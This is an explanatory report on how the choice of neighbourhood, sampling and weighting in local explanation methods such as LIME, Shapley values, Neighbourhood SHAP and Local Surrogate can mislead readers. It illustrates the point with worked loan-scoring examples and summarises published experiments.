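# How vague neighbourhoods and distances mislead readers of local model-agnostic explanations

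## What a local explanation is and why it needs a neighbourhood

A local model-agnostic explanation explains one prediction of a machine-learning model using only the model's outputs for chosen inputs. Whoever produces it treats the model, written f, as a black box, querying it as often as they need without looking inside. The instance, x, is the input whose prediction they want to explain, and d is the number of its features, such as income or age. "Model-agnostic" means that the same procedure works whether f is a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a scoring service that a bank rents from a supplier. Well-known methods include LIME, which fits a simple model to f around x; Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features; and counterfactuals, which are inputs close to x that receive a different prediction.

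A local explanation describes a model's behaviour only near a given input, x. A short description of everything a complicated model does would be wrong in many places, but one that covers only the area around x has a chance of being right. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, therefore asked for local fidelity, meaning that the explanation must match how the model behaves "in the vicinity of the instance being predicted". The user's settings determine how far that vicinity extends and in what units it is measured.

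A made-up bank scores loan applicants and lends to anyone who scores at least 0.5. The score is 0.01 for every thousand euros of yearly income, plus 0.2 if the applicant's debts are 8,000 euros or less. An applicant with an income of 35,000 euros and debts of 10,000 euros scores 0.35, so the bank refuses her. Real scoring models have many more features and no formula this simple, but here anyone can check an explanation by hand. The applicant cannot see the rule, so she can only try variants of her application and see how the score changes.

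### From queries to coefficients

LIME and many related methods turn such trials into an explanation by the same route:

1. Make perturbed samples, z: artificial inputs that probe the black box, such as the same applicant with 33,000 euros of income or 12,000 euros of debt.
2. Send every sample to f and record the score.
3. Give each sample a weight, usually larger the closer it lies to x. Some methods skip this step.
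4. Fit a surrogate, g, to the recorded scores. The surrogate is a model simple enough to read, and errors on heavily weighted samples count most in the fit.
5. Read the explanation off g. If g is linear, its coefficients are the explanation: a positive coefficient on income means that, among these samples, higher income went with a higher score.

The samples and their weights make up the neighbourhood. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) trace the major differences between surrogate methods to the sampling and weighting steps. They call "local" a "loose term" for closeness under whatever distance the application or the user imposes.

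LIME's version of the fitting step is a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate with the lowest total. G is the family of permitted surrogates, in practice linear models. For each sample, f(z) is the black box's output and g(z′) is the surrogate's. z′ is the sample's interpretable representation, a simplified set of features that people can read. For a text, it is a row of ones and zeros showing which words are present, and for a photograph, it records which patches are shown or greyed out. LIME squares the difference between the two outputs, multiplies it by the weight π_x(z), and adds up the results. Ω(g) is a penalty on complexity. In the 2016 paper, it is infinite for any surrogate with more than K features and zero otherwise, so it limits the surrogate to K features, a number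 the user sets. The software first picks K features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

The weight comes from a kernel, a function that turns distance into a number between 0 and 1. A common form is exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D is the distance from x to the sample and σ is the kernel width. A sample at distance σ gets a weight of 0.61, one at 2σ gets 0.14, and one at 3σ gets about 0.01. Ribeiro and colleagues leave out the 2, so their width is √2 times σ for the same kernel.

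The objective works for any D, any σ and any source of samples, and its solution is correct for the neighbourhood they define. Suppose an analyst spreads samples evenly around the refused applicant and weights them equally. If the debts vary by at most 1,000 euros either way, no sample reaches the 8,000-euro threshold, and the surrogate's coefficients per thousand euros are 0.010 for income and 0 for debt. If the debts vary by up to 4,000 euros, the income coefficient is still 0.010, but the debt coefficient is −0.028, nearly three times as large in size. At 10,000 euros, the debt coefficient is −0.014. Each set of coefficients is the exact least-squares solution for its samples, but an applicant who receives only the coefficients cannot tell how widely the debts were varied.

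Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalised this dependence. They showed that eight popular methods, including LIME and a Shapley-based one, all approximate f with a linear model and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they score errors. They then proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in G can achieve over the whole input space. However well a surrogate fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d(f, G). The proof finds an input where the surrogate does badly and builds a neighbourhood around it. If f is itself linear, d(f, G) is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any error. The second neighbourhood also need not be near x, so the theorem isn't a problem for a reader who stays within the first, but that reader needs to know where the first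 one ends.

### Four questions about one refusal

"Why did the bank refuse me?" can stand for several questions that have different answers, even for a model as simple as this one.

**How does f change at x?** The answer is the slope of the score in each feature at the applicant's exact position. Another thousand euros of income adds 0.01 to the score, and a small change in debt in either direction leaves it unchanged. A reader who took this at face value would conclude that only income matters. A surrogate fitted on a very small neighbourhood approximates these slopes.

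**Which way does the nearest decision boundary run?** The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. The stretch of the bank's boundary closest to the applicant lies at debts of 8,000 euros, for incomes between 30,000 and 50,000 euros. Along this stretch, debt determines the decision and small differences in income have no effect, so debt ranks above income, the reverse of the ranking that the slope gives. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) built their work in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* on this question. They hold that the purpose of a local surrogate is to approximate the piece of boundary that matters for the prediction.

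**How does x differ from the average case?** Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players. The chapter *Shapley Values* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* treats the instance's feature values as the players and the prediction minus the average prediction as the payout. Suppose the bank's applicants earn 47,000 euros on average and one in four has debts of 8,000 euros or less. The average score is then 0.47 + 0.05 = 0.52, which is 0.17 above the refused applicant's score. Because the score is a sum, if income and debt are independent, each feature's share is its own term minus that term's average, which gives −0.12 for income and −0.05 for debt. The sign of the income share depends on the other applicants, since at a bank with the same model whose applicants earn 28,000 euros on average, it would be +0.07.

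**What is the smallest change that would flip the outcome?** The answer is a counterfactual, which Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, define as the input z closest to x among all inputs that receive a different label. If distance is measured in euros, the applicant's counterfactual is to pay off 2,000 euros of debt, because the alternative, earning 15,000 euros more, is a larger change. This change goes straight across the nearest boundary, but it is specific to this applicant. Someone with the same debts and an income of 28,000 euros who also pays off 2,000 euros reaches 0.48, and the bank still refuses.

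Even a feature with a linear effect can get different scores from different explanation methods. Han and colleagues showed that, for a linear f, methods that add small amounts of noise to x recover the model's coefficients, while methods that switch features on and off return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. They confirmed this on 100 test cases, using a linear regression that predicts life expectancy from 20 country-level features. The refused applicant's income would get 0.01 from a method that adds noise and 0.35 from one that switches between her income and zero. The larger number is the difference between the model's output for her and its output for an otherwise identical applicant who earns nothing. Shapley values are based on a similar comparison, but with the average in place of zero.

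### What counts as a misinterpretation

In this report, misinterpreting an explanation means either taking the answer to one question as the answer to another, or applying an answer outside the region where it was computed. Both can happen even when the computation is correct.

The applicant makes the first error if she sees −0.12 next to income and concludes that a higher income would lower her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, warn that a positive attribution likewise does not in general mean that raising the feature raises the output. Nor does an attribution of zero mean that the feature has no effect. An applicant who earns exactly the average 47,000 euros has an income share of 0, yet each additional thousand euros still adds 0.01 to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers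 took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival measure.

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a stronger result about every method, such as Shapley values, whose attributions sum to f(x) minus the average prediction and which treats each feature separately when features do not interact. If f may be any member of a class as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a reader who sees only the attributions cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss at telling whether f rises or falls with a feature near x. This is a worst-case result over all such models, so it does not mean that every attribution is misleading, but the researchers also found failures on average across eight standard datasets. Part of the problem is that these methods depend on how f behaves for a reference population, which may lie far from x.

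The second error is to apply an explanation outside its region. The applicant would make this error if she concluded from a debt coefficient of 0 that repaying debt wouldn't help her. The coefficient is correct for changes of up to 1,000 euros, but she needs to know the effect of a 2,000-euro change. Bilodeau and colleagues regard this failure of local methods as well understood among researchers, but an applicant who has only a bar chart may not recognise it, because the chart need not show the region.

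Bordt and colleagues compare explanation methods with statistics, where scientists routinely misread p-values even though p-values have an exact meaning. They argue that many explanation methods have a worse problem, because there is no agreed question that the methods answer. "Which features are important?" is too vague to be that question, because different attribution methods give very different results for it and so cannot all be measuring the same thing. They view counterfactuals more favourably, because it is clear what a counterfactual tells a reader and what it leaves open.

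### How the neighbourhood became a problem

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME, wrote in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that different explanations, including counterfactual ones, serve different information needs. They counted the freedom to choose among them as an advantage of treating the model as a black box. They also warned that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, since a flexible model can use the same feature differently in different places. In the main LIME paper, they conceded that a model may be too curved even near x for any linear surrogate to be faithful, and suggested measuring the fit on the samples and showing the result to the user.

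In a 2018 workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues criticised how LIME defines the neighbourhood. They distinguished features that influence predictions across the whole dataset from features that matter only in small areas, much as the first splits of a decision tree affect every case and the last ones only a few. They argued that LIME tends to hide the local features behind the global ones, and that narrowing the kernel is not enough to fix this. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examined sources of uncertainty in the way LIME trains its surrogates. Molnar, in his textbook chapter *LIME*, calls the choice of neighbourhood for tabular data an "unsolved problem" and the method's biggest. He advises trying several kernel settings and seeing whether the explanations make sense, and admits that this is the best he can offer. This advice is of limited help, because an explanation that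 makes sense to the analyst may still be wrong about the model.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) is a weaker source for this complaint than its title suggests, because it does not list the choice of neighbourhood as a pitfall. It concentrates on global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour, though it adds that many of its pitfalls also affect local ones. Its opening warning against assuming that one method suits every purpose still applies here, as does its demand that analysts state their goal in detail before they start.

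*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many modified versions of LIME and still lists locality as one of five classes of known problems. It defines the locality problem as samples that fail to represent the local decision boundary. That definition suits questions about the boundary, but someone who wanted the slope at x, or a comparison with the average, would need a different one.

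Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) take this point furthest in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*. They too start from a refused loan. The customer may want to know what separates her from similar customers whom the bank accepted, while a regulator examining the same model may want signs of discrimination. These needs require different information from f, and so different mathematical objectives. They argue that researchers have been "proposing solutions first, before defining the problem itself". Bordt and colleagues would go further in the regulator's case and use a fairness measure, because statistics for detecting discrimination already exist.

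To show the result, Poyiadzi and colleagues took one small dataset, two interlocking crescents of points known as half-moons, trained a neural network on it, and plotted the samples that several methods generate for the same instance. The clouds of points look very different. The recipes behind them, as the paper describes them, are these:

| Method | Where the samples lie | What sets the weights |
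|---|---|---|
| LIME | A bell-shaped cloud around x | Straight-line distance to x |
| GSLS (the method of Laugel and colleagues) | A ball around the nearest point of the other class | No weights |
| LEAP | A cloud around x, within a simplified space that follows the local shape of the data | Distance within that space |
| PALEX | Mixtures of x's own values and values from the training data | How often the sample and x share frequent patterns in the data |
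| LORE | Points of both classes near x, from an evolutionary search | No weights |
| KernelSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) | Every combination of features fixed at x's values, with the rest averaged out | How many features the combination fixes |

KernelSHAP's weights depart furthest from the everyday idea of nearness. A sample that shares s of its d feature values with x gets the weight (d − 1) / (C(d, s) · s · (d − s)), where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from d. With four features, a sample that shares only one value with x has a weight of 0.25, the same as one that shares three, while a sample that shares two has a weight of 0.125. This weighting is correct for dividing up a gap from the average, but it would be a strange choice for describing what happens close to x.

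The half-moons picture shows that the neighbourhoods differ, but it doesn't measure how often the explanations differ. The paper gives only one example of conflicting explanations, from LIME and KernelSHAP, for a random forest's prediction about a randomly chosen person in the Adult census dataset. The criticism that methods work backwards also fits some methods better than others. Shapley values have a precise objective, and the paper objects instead to KernelSHAP's approximations, which assume independent features and a linear black box. GSLS also has a stated target, the nearest point on the boundary, as Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge.

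LIME is the clearest example of this problem, even in the 2021 paper's own account of it. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe LIME there as sampling a cloud of points centred on x. But Laugel and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2021 paper, had already reported that LIME samples from the spread of the whole dataset, wherever x is. Molnar describes LIME's treatment of tabular data in the same way.

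## Samples drawn from the whole dataset

Laugel and colleagues say LIME centres its samples for tabular data on the dataset's average, while Poyiadzi and colleagues say it centres them on the instance. LIME's code settles the question, but its official documentation has wording to support both. The description of the tabular explainer refers to "the means and stds in the training data", while the description of the function that produces an explanation refers to "perturbing features from the instance".

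### LIME's sampling rule

With the default settings, the source code of LIME handles a table of numbers in these steps:

1. Cut each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the training rows.
2. For every sample and every feature, pick a bin at random, as often as it occurs in the training data. The picks are independent of one another and of the instance.
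3. Draw a number from inside each chosen bin and send the resulting row to the black box.
4. For the surrogate, replace each number with a one if it lies in the same bin as the instance's value, and with a zero if it doesn't.
5. Weight the sample by how many ones it has.

The samples therefore cover the whole dataset, and the instance has no influence on them before the fourth step. If the user switches the bins off, the code draws each feature from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the training data's mean and standard deviation, as Laugel and colleagues described. Another setting, `sample_around_instance`, centres that distribution on the instance, which gives the version in Poyiadzi and colleagues. It is off by default and works only when the bins are off. A user who turns it on but keeps the bins gets the default samples and no warning. Even when the setting works, the samples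 spread as widely as the whole dataset.

The maintainers added this setting after the first releases, according to LIME's *Releases* page. Their to-do list in LIME's repository includes finding better ways to sample around a data point in tabular data.

### What the weights add

Only the weights favour samples near the instance, and in the default mode they depend on how many features fall in a different bin from the instance's. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) note in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* that any two instances that share all their bins therefore receive the same explanation. They also observe that, for an instance at (1, 1, 1), a sample at (1, 1, 10000) can outweigh one at (1, 2, 2), even though it is much farther away in the data, because it differs from the instance in one bin rather than two.

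LIME's default weights do little to favour samples close to the refused loan applicant, who has an income of 35,000 euros and debts of 10,000 euros. One in sixteen of LIME's samples falls in her bin for both features, six in sixteen match her in one, and nine in sixteen match her in neither. The default kernel gives each sample in these groups a weight of 1, 0.64 and 0.41 respectively. Samples that match her in both bins therefore carry 12% of the total weight, and samples that match her in neither carry 43%.

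One in four of the bank's applicants has debts of 8,000 euros or less, so the lowest debt bin ends exactly at the bank's threshold, and hers is the next one up. No sample in her bin gets the 0.2 points for low debt, while every sample in the lowest bin, one of the other three, does. LIME's debt coefficient is therefore 0 − 0.2/3 = −0.067, apart from sampling noise and a slight shrinkage in the fit. The kernel width does not affect this value, because the bank's score is a sum of separate terms and a sample's weight does not depend on which of the other three debt bins it falls in.

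Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) explain in *bLIMEy* that binned LIME measures whether a value inside the instance's range has a positive or negative effect compared with one outside it. The figure of −0.067 is correct for that comparison. It averages a gain of 0.2 from moving down one bin with no gain from moving up one or two. The applicant can't learn from it that small changes in her debt have no effect, or that repaying 2,000 euros would gain her the full 0.2.

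Weights matter more when a model uses different features for different people. Suppose another lender scores its newer customers on their savings and everyone else on their repayment record. Let X1 stand for savings, X2 for repayment record and X3 for the length of the customer relationship, each measured from its average. Then:

f = X1 if X3 is negative, and X2 otherwise

The three features are independent, and X3 follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For a customer at x3 = −1, the score depends on savings alone, and the slope in X2 is zero. If the analyst switches LIME's bins off, the surrogate's slope for X2 equals the share of the total weight that lies on samples with X3 at or above zero, since those are the samples for which f uses X2. With LIME's default kernel width for three features, 1.30, the share depends on the sampling rule:

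| Sampling rule | Share of weight on samples for which f uses X2 |
|---|---|
| Whole dataset, no weights | 0.50 |
| Whole dataset with bins (LIME's default) | 0.46 |
| Whole dataset without bins | 0.32 |
| Around the instance, without bins | 0.10 |

In the default mode, the contrast between the customer's X2 bin and the other X2 bins is multiplied by 0.46. This factor is the same for every customer with a negative x3, however far below the cut-off she is, because the two lower X3 bins count as equally different from the two upper ones. Centring the samples on the instance removes most of the error, but at this width a tenth of the weight still lies on customers on the other side of the cut-off.

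### The half-moons test

Laugel and colleagues argue that LIME hides locally important features behind globally important ones. They tested this on the half-moons dataset because it has only two features, so the answer is visible on a plot.

They generated 1,000 points, split them into training and test sets, and trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, using the default settings of a standard software library. The forest reached an AUC of 0.93 on the test set. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one class above a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then ran LIME at three points scattered across the dataset. For each point, they drew the surrogate's decision boundary, which is the line where its output is 0.5.

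LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in different directions near the three points. The nearby stretches of the boundary were much steeper than LIME's lines. At one point, LIME's line sloped upwards where the closest stretch of boundary sloped downwards.

In another example, LIME's line at a randomly picked point was almost horizontal. A horizontal boundary means that the feature on the vertical axis decides the class, which is roughly true of the half-moons as a whole. Near that point, though, the real boundary is closer to vertical, so the feature on the horizontal axis matters more. An analyst who read LIME's coefficients as a description of that area would rank the two features in the wrong order.

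To put a number on the mismatch, Laugel and colleagues defined Local Fidelity. In the notation used here it is:

LocalFid(x, g) = Acc over z in V_x of ( f(z), g(z) )

V_x is a ball of radius r centred on x, used only to evaluate the surrogate g and not to fit it. The analyst fills the ball with evenly spread points z, classifies them with both g and the black box f, and computes a measure of agreement, Acc. Laugel and colleagues used AUC for this measure. They expressed r as a percentage of the distance from x to the farthest point in the dataset, so that its values would be comparable across datasets.

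For all three points, LIME's Local Fidelity was clearly worse at small radii than at large ones. A surrogate that described the area around x would match the forest better close to x than further away. When Laugel and colleagues coloured every test point by its score at a radius of 0.3, the low scores lay where the forest's boundary departs from the overall trend of the data. How far such scores can be trusted is a separate question, but here they match the plots.

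Narrowing the kernel from the default width of 1.06 to 0.5 turned LIME's line at the randomly picked point towards the real boundary, though not far enough. Tuning the width for performance raised the average score over the whole half-moons test set from 0.89 to 0.96, almost level with the 0.97 of the boundary-centred method that Laugel and colleagues proposed instead. Much of the trouble on this dataset therefore came from a kernel too wide to counteract the sampling.

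Sokol and colleagues object that the comparison was unfair to LIME because the experiments ran it with the bins switched off. They consider the bins essential to how LIME works on tables because, in their view, the bins make its samples local. The plots support their account of the set-up, since a binned surrogate with two features has only four possible outputs and could not produce a sloping straight line. The half-moons result therefore concerns a setting that users have to choose, but that doesn't make the default safe. The bins change what the surrogate compares, but the samples still come from the whole dataset. For the lender above, the default put more weight on the wrong kind of customer than the unbinned version did.

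In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) showed mathematically that, with enough samples, the default version gives a coefficient near zero to any feature the black box never uses, even when it samples from the whole dataset. A coefficient clearly different from zero therefore indicates that f uses the feature for some inputs, though those inputs may be nothing like x.

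### Shapley values draw on the whole population too

Shapley values are also "local" in the sense that each set of scores belongs to one instance, and they too rest on samples from everywhere. The score of feature j is:

φ_j = average over S of [ v(S ∪ j) − v(S) ]

S is a random set of features other than j, the feature being scored. The value v(S) is the average output of f when the features in S keep the instance's values and the rest come from the population. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe the usual version as picking a random individual, giving that person the instance's values for a random set of features, and then also giving them the instance's value for feature j. The score of j is the average change in the output at that last step.

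A new customer of the second lender has x1 = 1, x2 = 4 and a negative x3. Her savings are slightly above average and her repayment record is excellent, but because she is new, f uses only her savings and gives her a score of 1. The averages of X1 and X2 are zero, and X3 is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average score is 0 and her Shapley values must add up to 1.

The simplest way to compute them is to reveal her three values one at a time, in every possible order, and note how the expected score changes:

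| Order of revealing | Change from X1 | Change from X2 | Change from X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2, X3 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| X1, X3, X2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| X2, X1, X3 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| X2, X3, X1 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| X3, X1, X2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X3, X2, X1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.75** | **1.0** | **−0.75** |

In the fourth row, the expected score is 0 before anything is known. Once x2 = 4 is known, there is an even chance that the lender will use it, so the expected score rises to 2. Learning that she is a new customer then shows that the lender will not use X2, so the expected score falls back to 0. Finally, learning her savings raises it to 1.

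Her repayment record, X2, gets the highest score of the three, although f doesn't use it for any new customer, including her. Changing it would leave her result at 1. Its score comes from the three orders that reveal it before X3, when the calculation is still averaging over both kinds of customer.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, proved a general theorem about this effect. It covers any f that divides the inputs into boxes and applies a separate linear formula inside each, provided that the features are independent. The Shapley value of a feature is then a sum with one term for every box, including all the boxes that do not contain x. For a feature l that plays no part in drawing the borders between boxes, their formula reduces to:

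φ_l = (x_l − E[X_l]) · Σ_k q_k · a_{l,k}

E[X_l] is the feature's average, and a_{l,k} is its slope in box k. The chance that a sample lands in box k is q_k, when a random set of its values comes from the instance and the rest come from the population. A feature that does define box borders, such as X3, has a further term for how its value changes the chances of landing in each box.

The lender's case has two boxes. For a new customer, q is 3/4 for her own box and 1/4 for the other, so X1 scores 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 and X2 scores 1/4 × 4 = 1.0. The distortion would be small if X3 were positive for only 2% of customers, because q for the second box would then be 0.01 and X2 would score 0.04. The distortion grows with the share of the population that the model treats differently from x, and with how unusual the instance's value is for the feature being scored.

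Amoukou and Brunel state that a feature can have a nonzero Shapley value even if it is both locally and "globally irrelevant", but by "globally irrelevant" they mean only that the borders between the model's regions don't depend on the feature. A feature whose slope is zero in every region gets zero from their formula. They also apply the theorem to piecewise linear neural networks, but the proof covers only boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The regions of such networks generally have slanted borders, so the proof fits decision trees better.

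Amoukou and Brunel's experiments support the same conclusion. In the simplest test, six independent features range from −1 to 1, and f equals X1 + X2 when X6 is at most zero and X3 + X4 otherwise. They set X6 aside and checked how many of each method's top two features were in use at the instance. Over 50 runs, LIME found 53% of the features in use and Shapley values found 41%. The Shapley result is puzzling because a global method that gives every instance the same ranking found 50%.

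The benchmark result for Shapley values is lower than the theorem implies. In this model, features in use receive three quarters of their value and the other features receive one quarter of theirs, which should put about 80% of the right features in the top two. The paper does not explain the gap, so the theorem is better evidence than the benchmark that the problem exists, and the benchmark is an unreliable measure of how often the problem changes a ranking.

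Amoukou and Brunel propose a remedy, R-LOCO, which replaces the whole population with a region. It first measures, for every row of data, how much leaving out each feature increases the prediction error. It then groups rows with similar results and reports the group's averages as the explanation for each member. In the simplest test, R-LOCO found 97% of the features that the model used, though this fell to 67% for a model with interactions between features.

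Amoukou and Brunel proved that if a group lies entirely inside one box, the slopes in other boxes cannot affect the scores of features that don't define the boxes' borders. If the group contains rows from other boxes, the error grows with their share. R-LOCO's scores also mean something different. They measure how much the model relies on a feature within the group and have no sign, so a customer could not tell from them whether a larger value of the feature raised or lowered her score.

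### Comparing the instance with its neighbours

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues keep the Shapley calculation and change the population. Their Neighbourhood SHAP still fills in missing features with values from other people, but people who resemble the instance count for more. The value of a set of features becomes a weighted average over L reference individuals:

v(S) = Σ_i w_i · f(x_S, values of individual i for the rest) / Σ_i w_i

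The weight w_i is exp(−D²/σ²), without the usual 2 in the denominator, where D is the distance between individual i and the instance, measured on the features to be filled in. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary Shapley values. Only the weights depend on the kernel width σ, so an analyst can compute the scores for many widths without querying the black box again.

For the new customer with the excellent repayment record, suppose only 10% of her neighbours are long-standing customers, the average of X1 is 0.5 and the average of X2 is 3. The scores for savings, repayment record and length of relationship become 0.475, 0.05 and −0.275. Savings now rank first, and the score for her repayment record, which f does not use, is close to zero. The total is 0.25 instead of 1 because the scores now add up to the difference between her result and the neighbours' average of 0.75.

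Ghalebikesabi and colleagues tested the idea on a similar two-feature function, which equals 2·x2² when x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With x2 fixed at 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x1 crosses zero, so x1 should matter most for instances close to the jump. On each side of the jump, ordinary Shapley values and LIME gave x1 the same score at any distance, while Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a smaller score for instances farther away.

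A plain linear surrogate fitted to nearby samples made a different error. For x1 between −0.4 and 0, it gave x2 a positive score, although raising x2 there lowers the output. Its neighbourhood extended across the jump, where the effect of x2 is larger and has the opposite sign. Sampling nearby points does not prevent this error if the neighbourhood includes a region where the model behaves differently.

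On real data, the choice of population can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution. One model in the 2021 paper predicts daily bicycle rentals. For a randomly picked hot day, with a normalised temperature of 0.82 against a median of 0.50, the ordinary Shapley value for temperature was positive, but the Neighbourhood SHAP value for a narrow kernel was negative. Both signs have some support in the rental records. The correlation between temperature and rentals is +0.47 across all days, but −0.08 among days whose normalised temperature is within 0.05 of this day's.

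Ghalebikesabi and colleagues conclude that warmth generally increases rentals but that the effect reverses on very hot days. A correlation of −0.08 is so close to zero that "levels off" would be safer than "reverses". The contrast is larger in a second case, on Boston house prices. The share of lower-status residents correlates with price at −0.76 overall, but at +0.15 among homes within one percentage point of the chosen one. The sign of the score also flipped between the wide and narrow kernels in this case.

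They also checked whether the scores could predict the model's output for altered inputs. On four datasets, scores computed with a narrow kernel predicted outputs near the instance significantly better than scores computed with a wide one. The advantage was smaller for datasets with more features, which they attribute to the difficulty of measuring distance across many features.

Neighbourhood SHAP has drawbacks, several of which its inventors list. The user must choose a distance measure and a kernel width. Where data are sparse, a narrow kernel leaves few individuals to average over, so the scores become erratic. As the width goes to infinity, the scores approach the ordinary Shapley values, and as it goes to zero, they all shrink to zero because the instance is compared only with itself.

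Even a narrow kernel therefore does not turn the scores into slopes. For a feature that defines no borders, the score is the slope multiplied by the distance between the instance and the reference average, so it is zero when the customer's value equals her neighbours' average. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend plotting the scores over a range of kernel widths to show where a sign or a ranking changes.

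### The reply that nothing has gone wrong

A defender of Shapley values can answer that the score of 1.0 for the repayment record is not an error. Shapley values compare a prediction with the average prediction, so the population has to include everyone. For someone who doesn't yet know how long the customer has been with the lender, an excellent record raises the expected prediction by 2 points. The negative score for X3 then reflects that she lost this benefit by being new. On this view, Amoukou and Brunel assume their conclusion when they require a local method to give no importance to a feature without influence at x, because a comparison with the average isn't meant to meet that requirement.

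The mathematics in the reply is correct. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues accept much of the reply, since they present Neighbourhood SHAP as a complement to ordinary Shapley values. Their supplement defines "Anti-Neighbourhood SHAP" as the difference between the two methods, for users who worry about what they lose by looking only at neighbours. A bank analyst who wants to know why one customer scored above the portfolio average has a good reason to use the whole portfolio.

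The same defence is harder to make for LIME, because it was designed to match the model near the instance. Binned LIME does give a correct comparison, as the debt coefficient of −0.067 showed, but few people who read "local" on a chart would guess that the comparison is with the whole dataset.

The reply also doesn't help a reader who has only the scores and wants to know what would happen if she changed something. Suppose a third lender uses the formula 0.75·X1 + 0.25·X2 + 0.75·X3 for everyone. For a customer with x1 = 1, x2 = 4 and x3 = −1, it gives the same prediction (1), average (0) and Shapley values (0.75, 1.0 and −0.75) as the second lender. If she improves her repayment record by one point, the third lender's prediction rises by 0.25, while the second lender's does not change.

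## Samples drawn around the nearest decision boundary

Laugel and colleagues criticised LIME for sampling from the whole dataset and proposed sampling around the decision boundary instead. Centring the samples on the instance would not be enough. If the bank refuses everyone who resembles an applicant, the samples around that applicant contain only refusals, with no loans for comparison. Their method, Local Surrogate, looks for the closest point on the boundary and fits the surrogate there. Poyiadzi and colleagues list it as GSLS.

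### How Local Surrogate works

To find the boundary, Local Surrogate uses the first part of Growing Spheres, an algorithm that Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*. They designed it for users who have no data except the instance itself. The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Draw n samples in a ball of radius η around x and classify them with f.
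2. If any of them falls in the other class, halve η and draw again, until every sample in the ball has the same class as x.
3. Draw samples in a shell of thickness η outside the ball, then in shells farther out, until one falls in the other class.
4. Keep the closest sample of the other class, x_border.
5. Draw N samples evenly in a ball of radius r around x_border and classify them with f.
6. Fit the surrogate g to these samples, giving them all the same weight, and read the explanation off g.

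The refused applicant has an income of 35,000 euros and debts of 10,000 euros. With distance measured in thousands of euros, the nearest boundary point is at debts of 8,000 euros, a distance of 2. A ball of radius 4 around that point covers incomes from 31,000 to 39,000 euros and debts from 4,000 to 12,000 euros. Inside it, the bank lends to everyone with debts of 8,000 euros or less and refuses everyone else. A linear surrogate fitted by least squares, with a loan counted as 1 and a refusal as 0, has coefficients per thousand euros of −0.212 for debt and 0 for income. The surrogate matches the direction of the boundary exactly, because only debt affects the decision inside this ball.

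The search is less exact when there are many features. The news dataset in the 2017 paper has 58, and in 58 dimensions a random step typically moves only about 13% of its length (1/√58) towards a given flat boundary. Unless n is enormous, the first sample to cross will tend to be farther away than the nearest boundary point and in a different direction, although Laugel and colleagues write that adequate settings guarantee finding one of the closest boundary points.

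### The 2018 results

Laugel and colleagues compared Local Surrogate with LIME on the half-moons and on four public datasets, using only the numerical features of the public datasets. The black box for the public datasets was a random forest of 200 trees. They set r to 0.3 throughout. The scores below are average Local Fidelity, the agreement between g and f in a ball around x, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows how much of Local Surrogate's lead disappears when LIME's kernel width is tuned.

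| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Local Surrogate | Share of the gap that tuning closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.06) | 0.97 (0.03) | 88% |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 (0.07) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.02) | 10% |
| Credit default | 0.67 (0.21) | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.12) | 17% |
| News popularity | 0.64 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.10) | 0.79 (0.07) | 20% |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.83 (0.13) | 0.98 (0.02) | None |

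Tuning LIME's width closes nearly all of the gap between LIME and Local Surrogate on the half-moons dataset, but at most a fifth of it on the other four datasets. The half-moons plots are therefore weaker evidence for Local Surrogate than the results on the other datasets. The paper reports a gain of 0.08 to 0.18 over both versions of LIME, but that range is correct only for the default version. The gain over the tuned version is 0.01 to 0.15.

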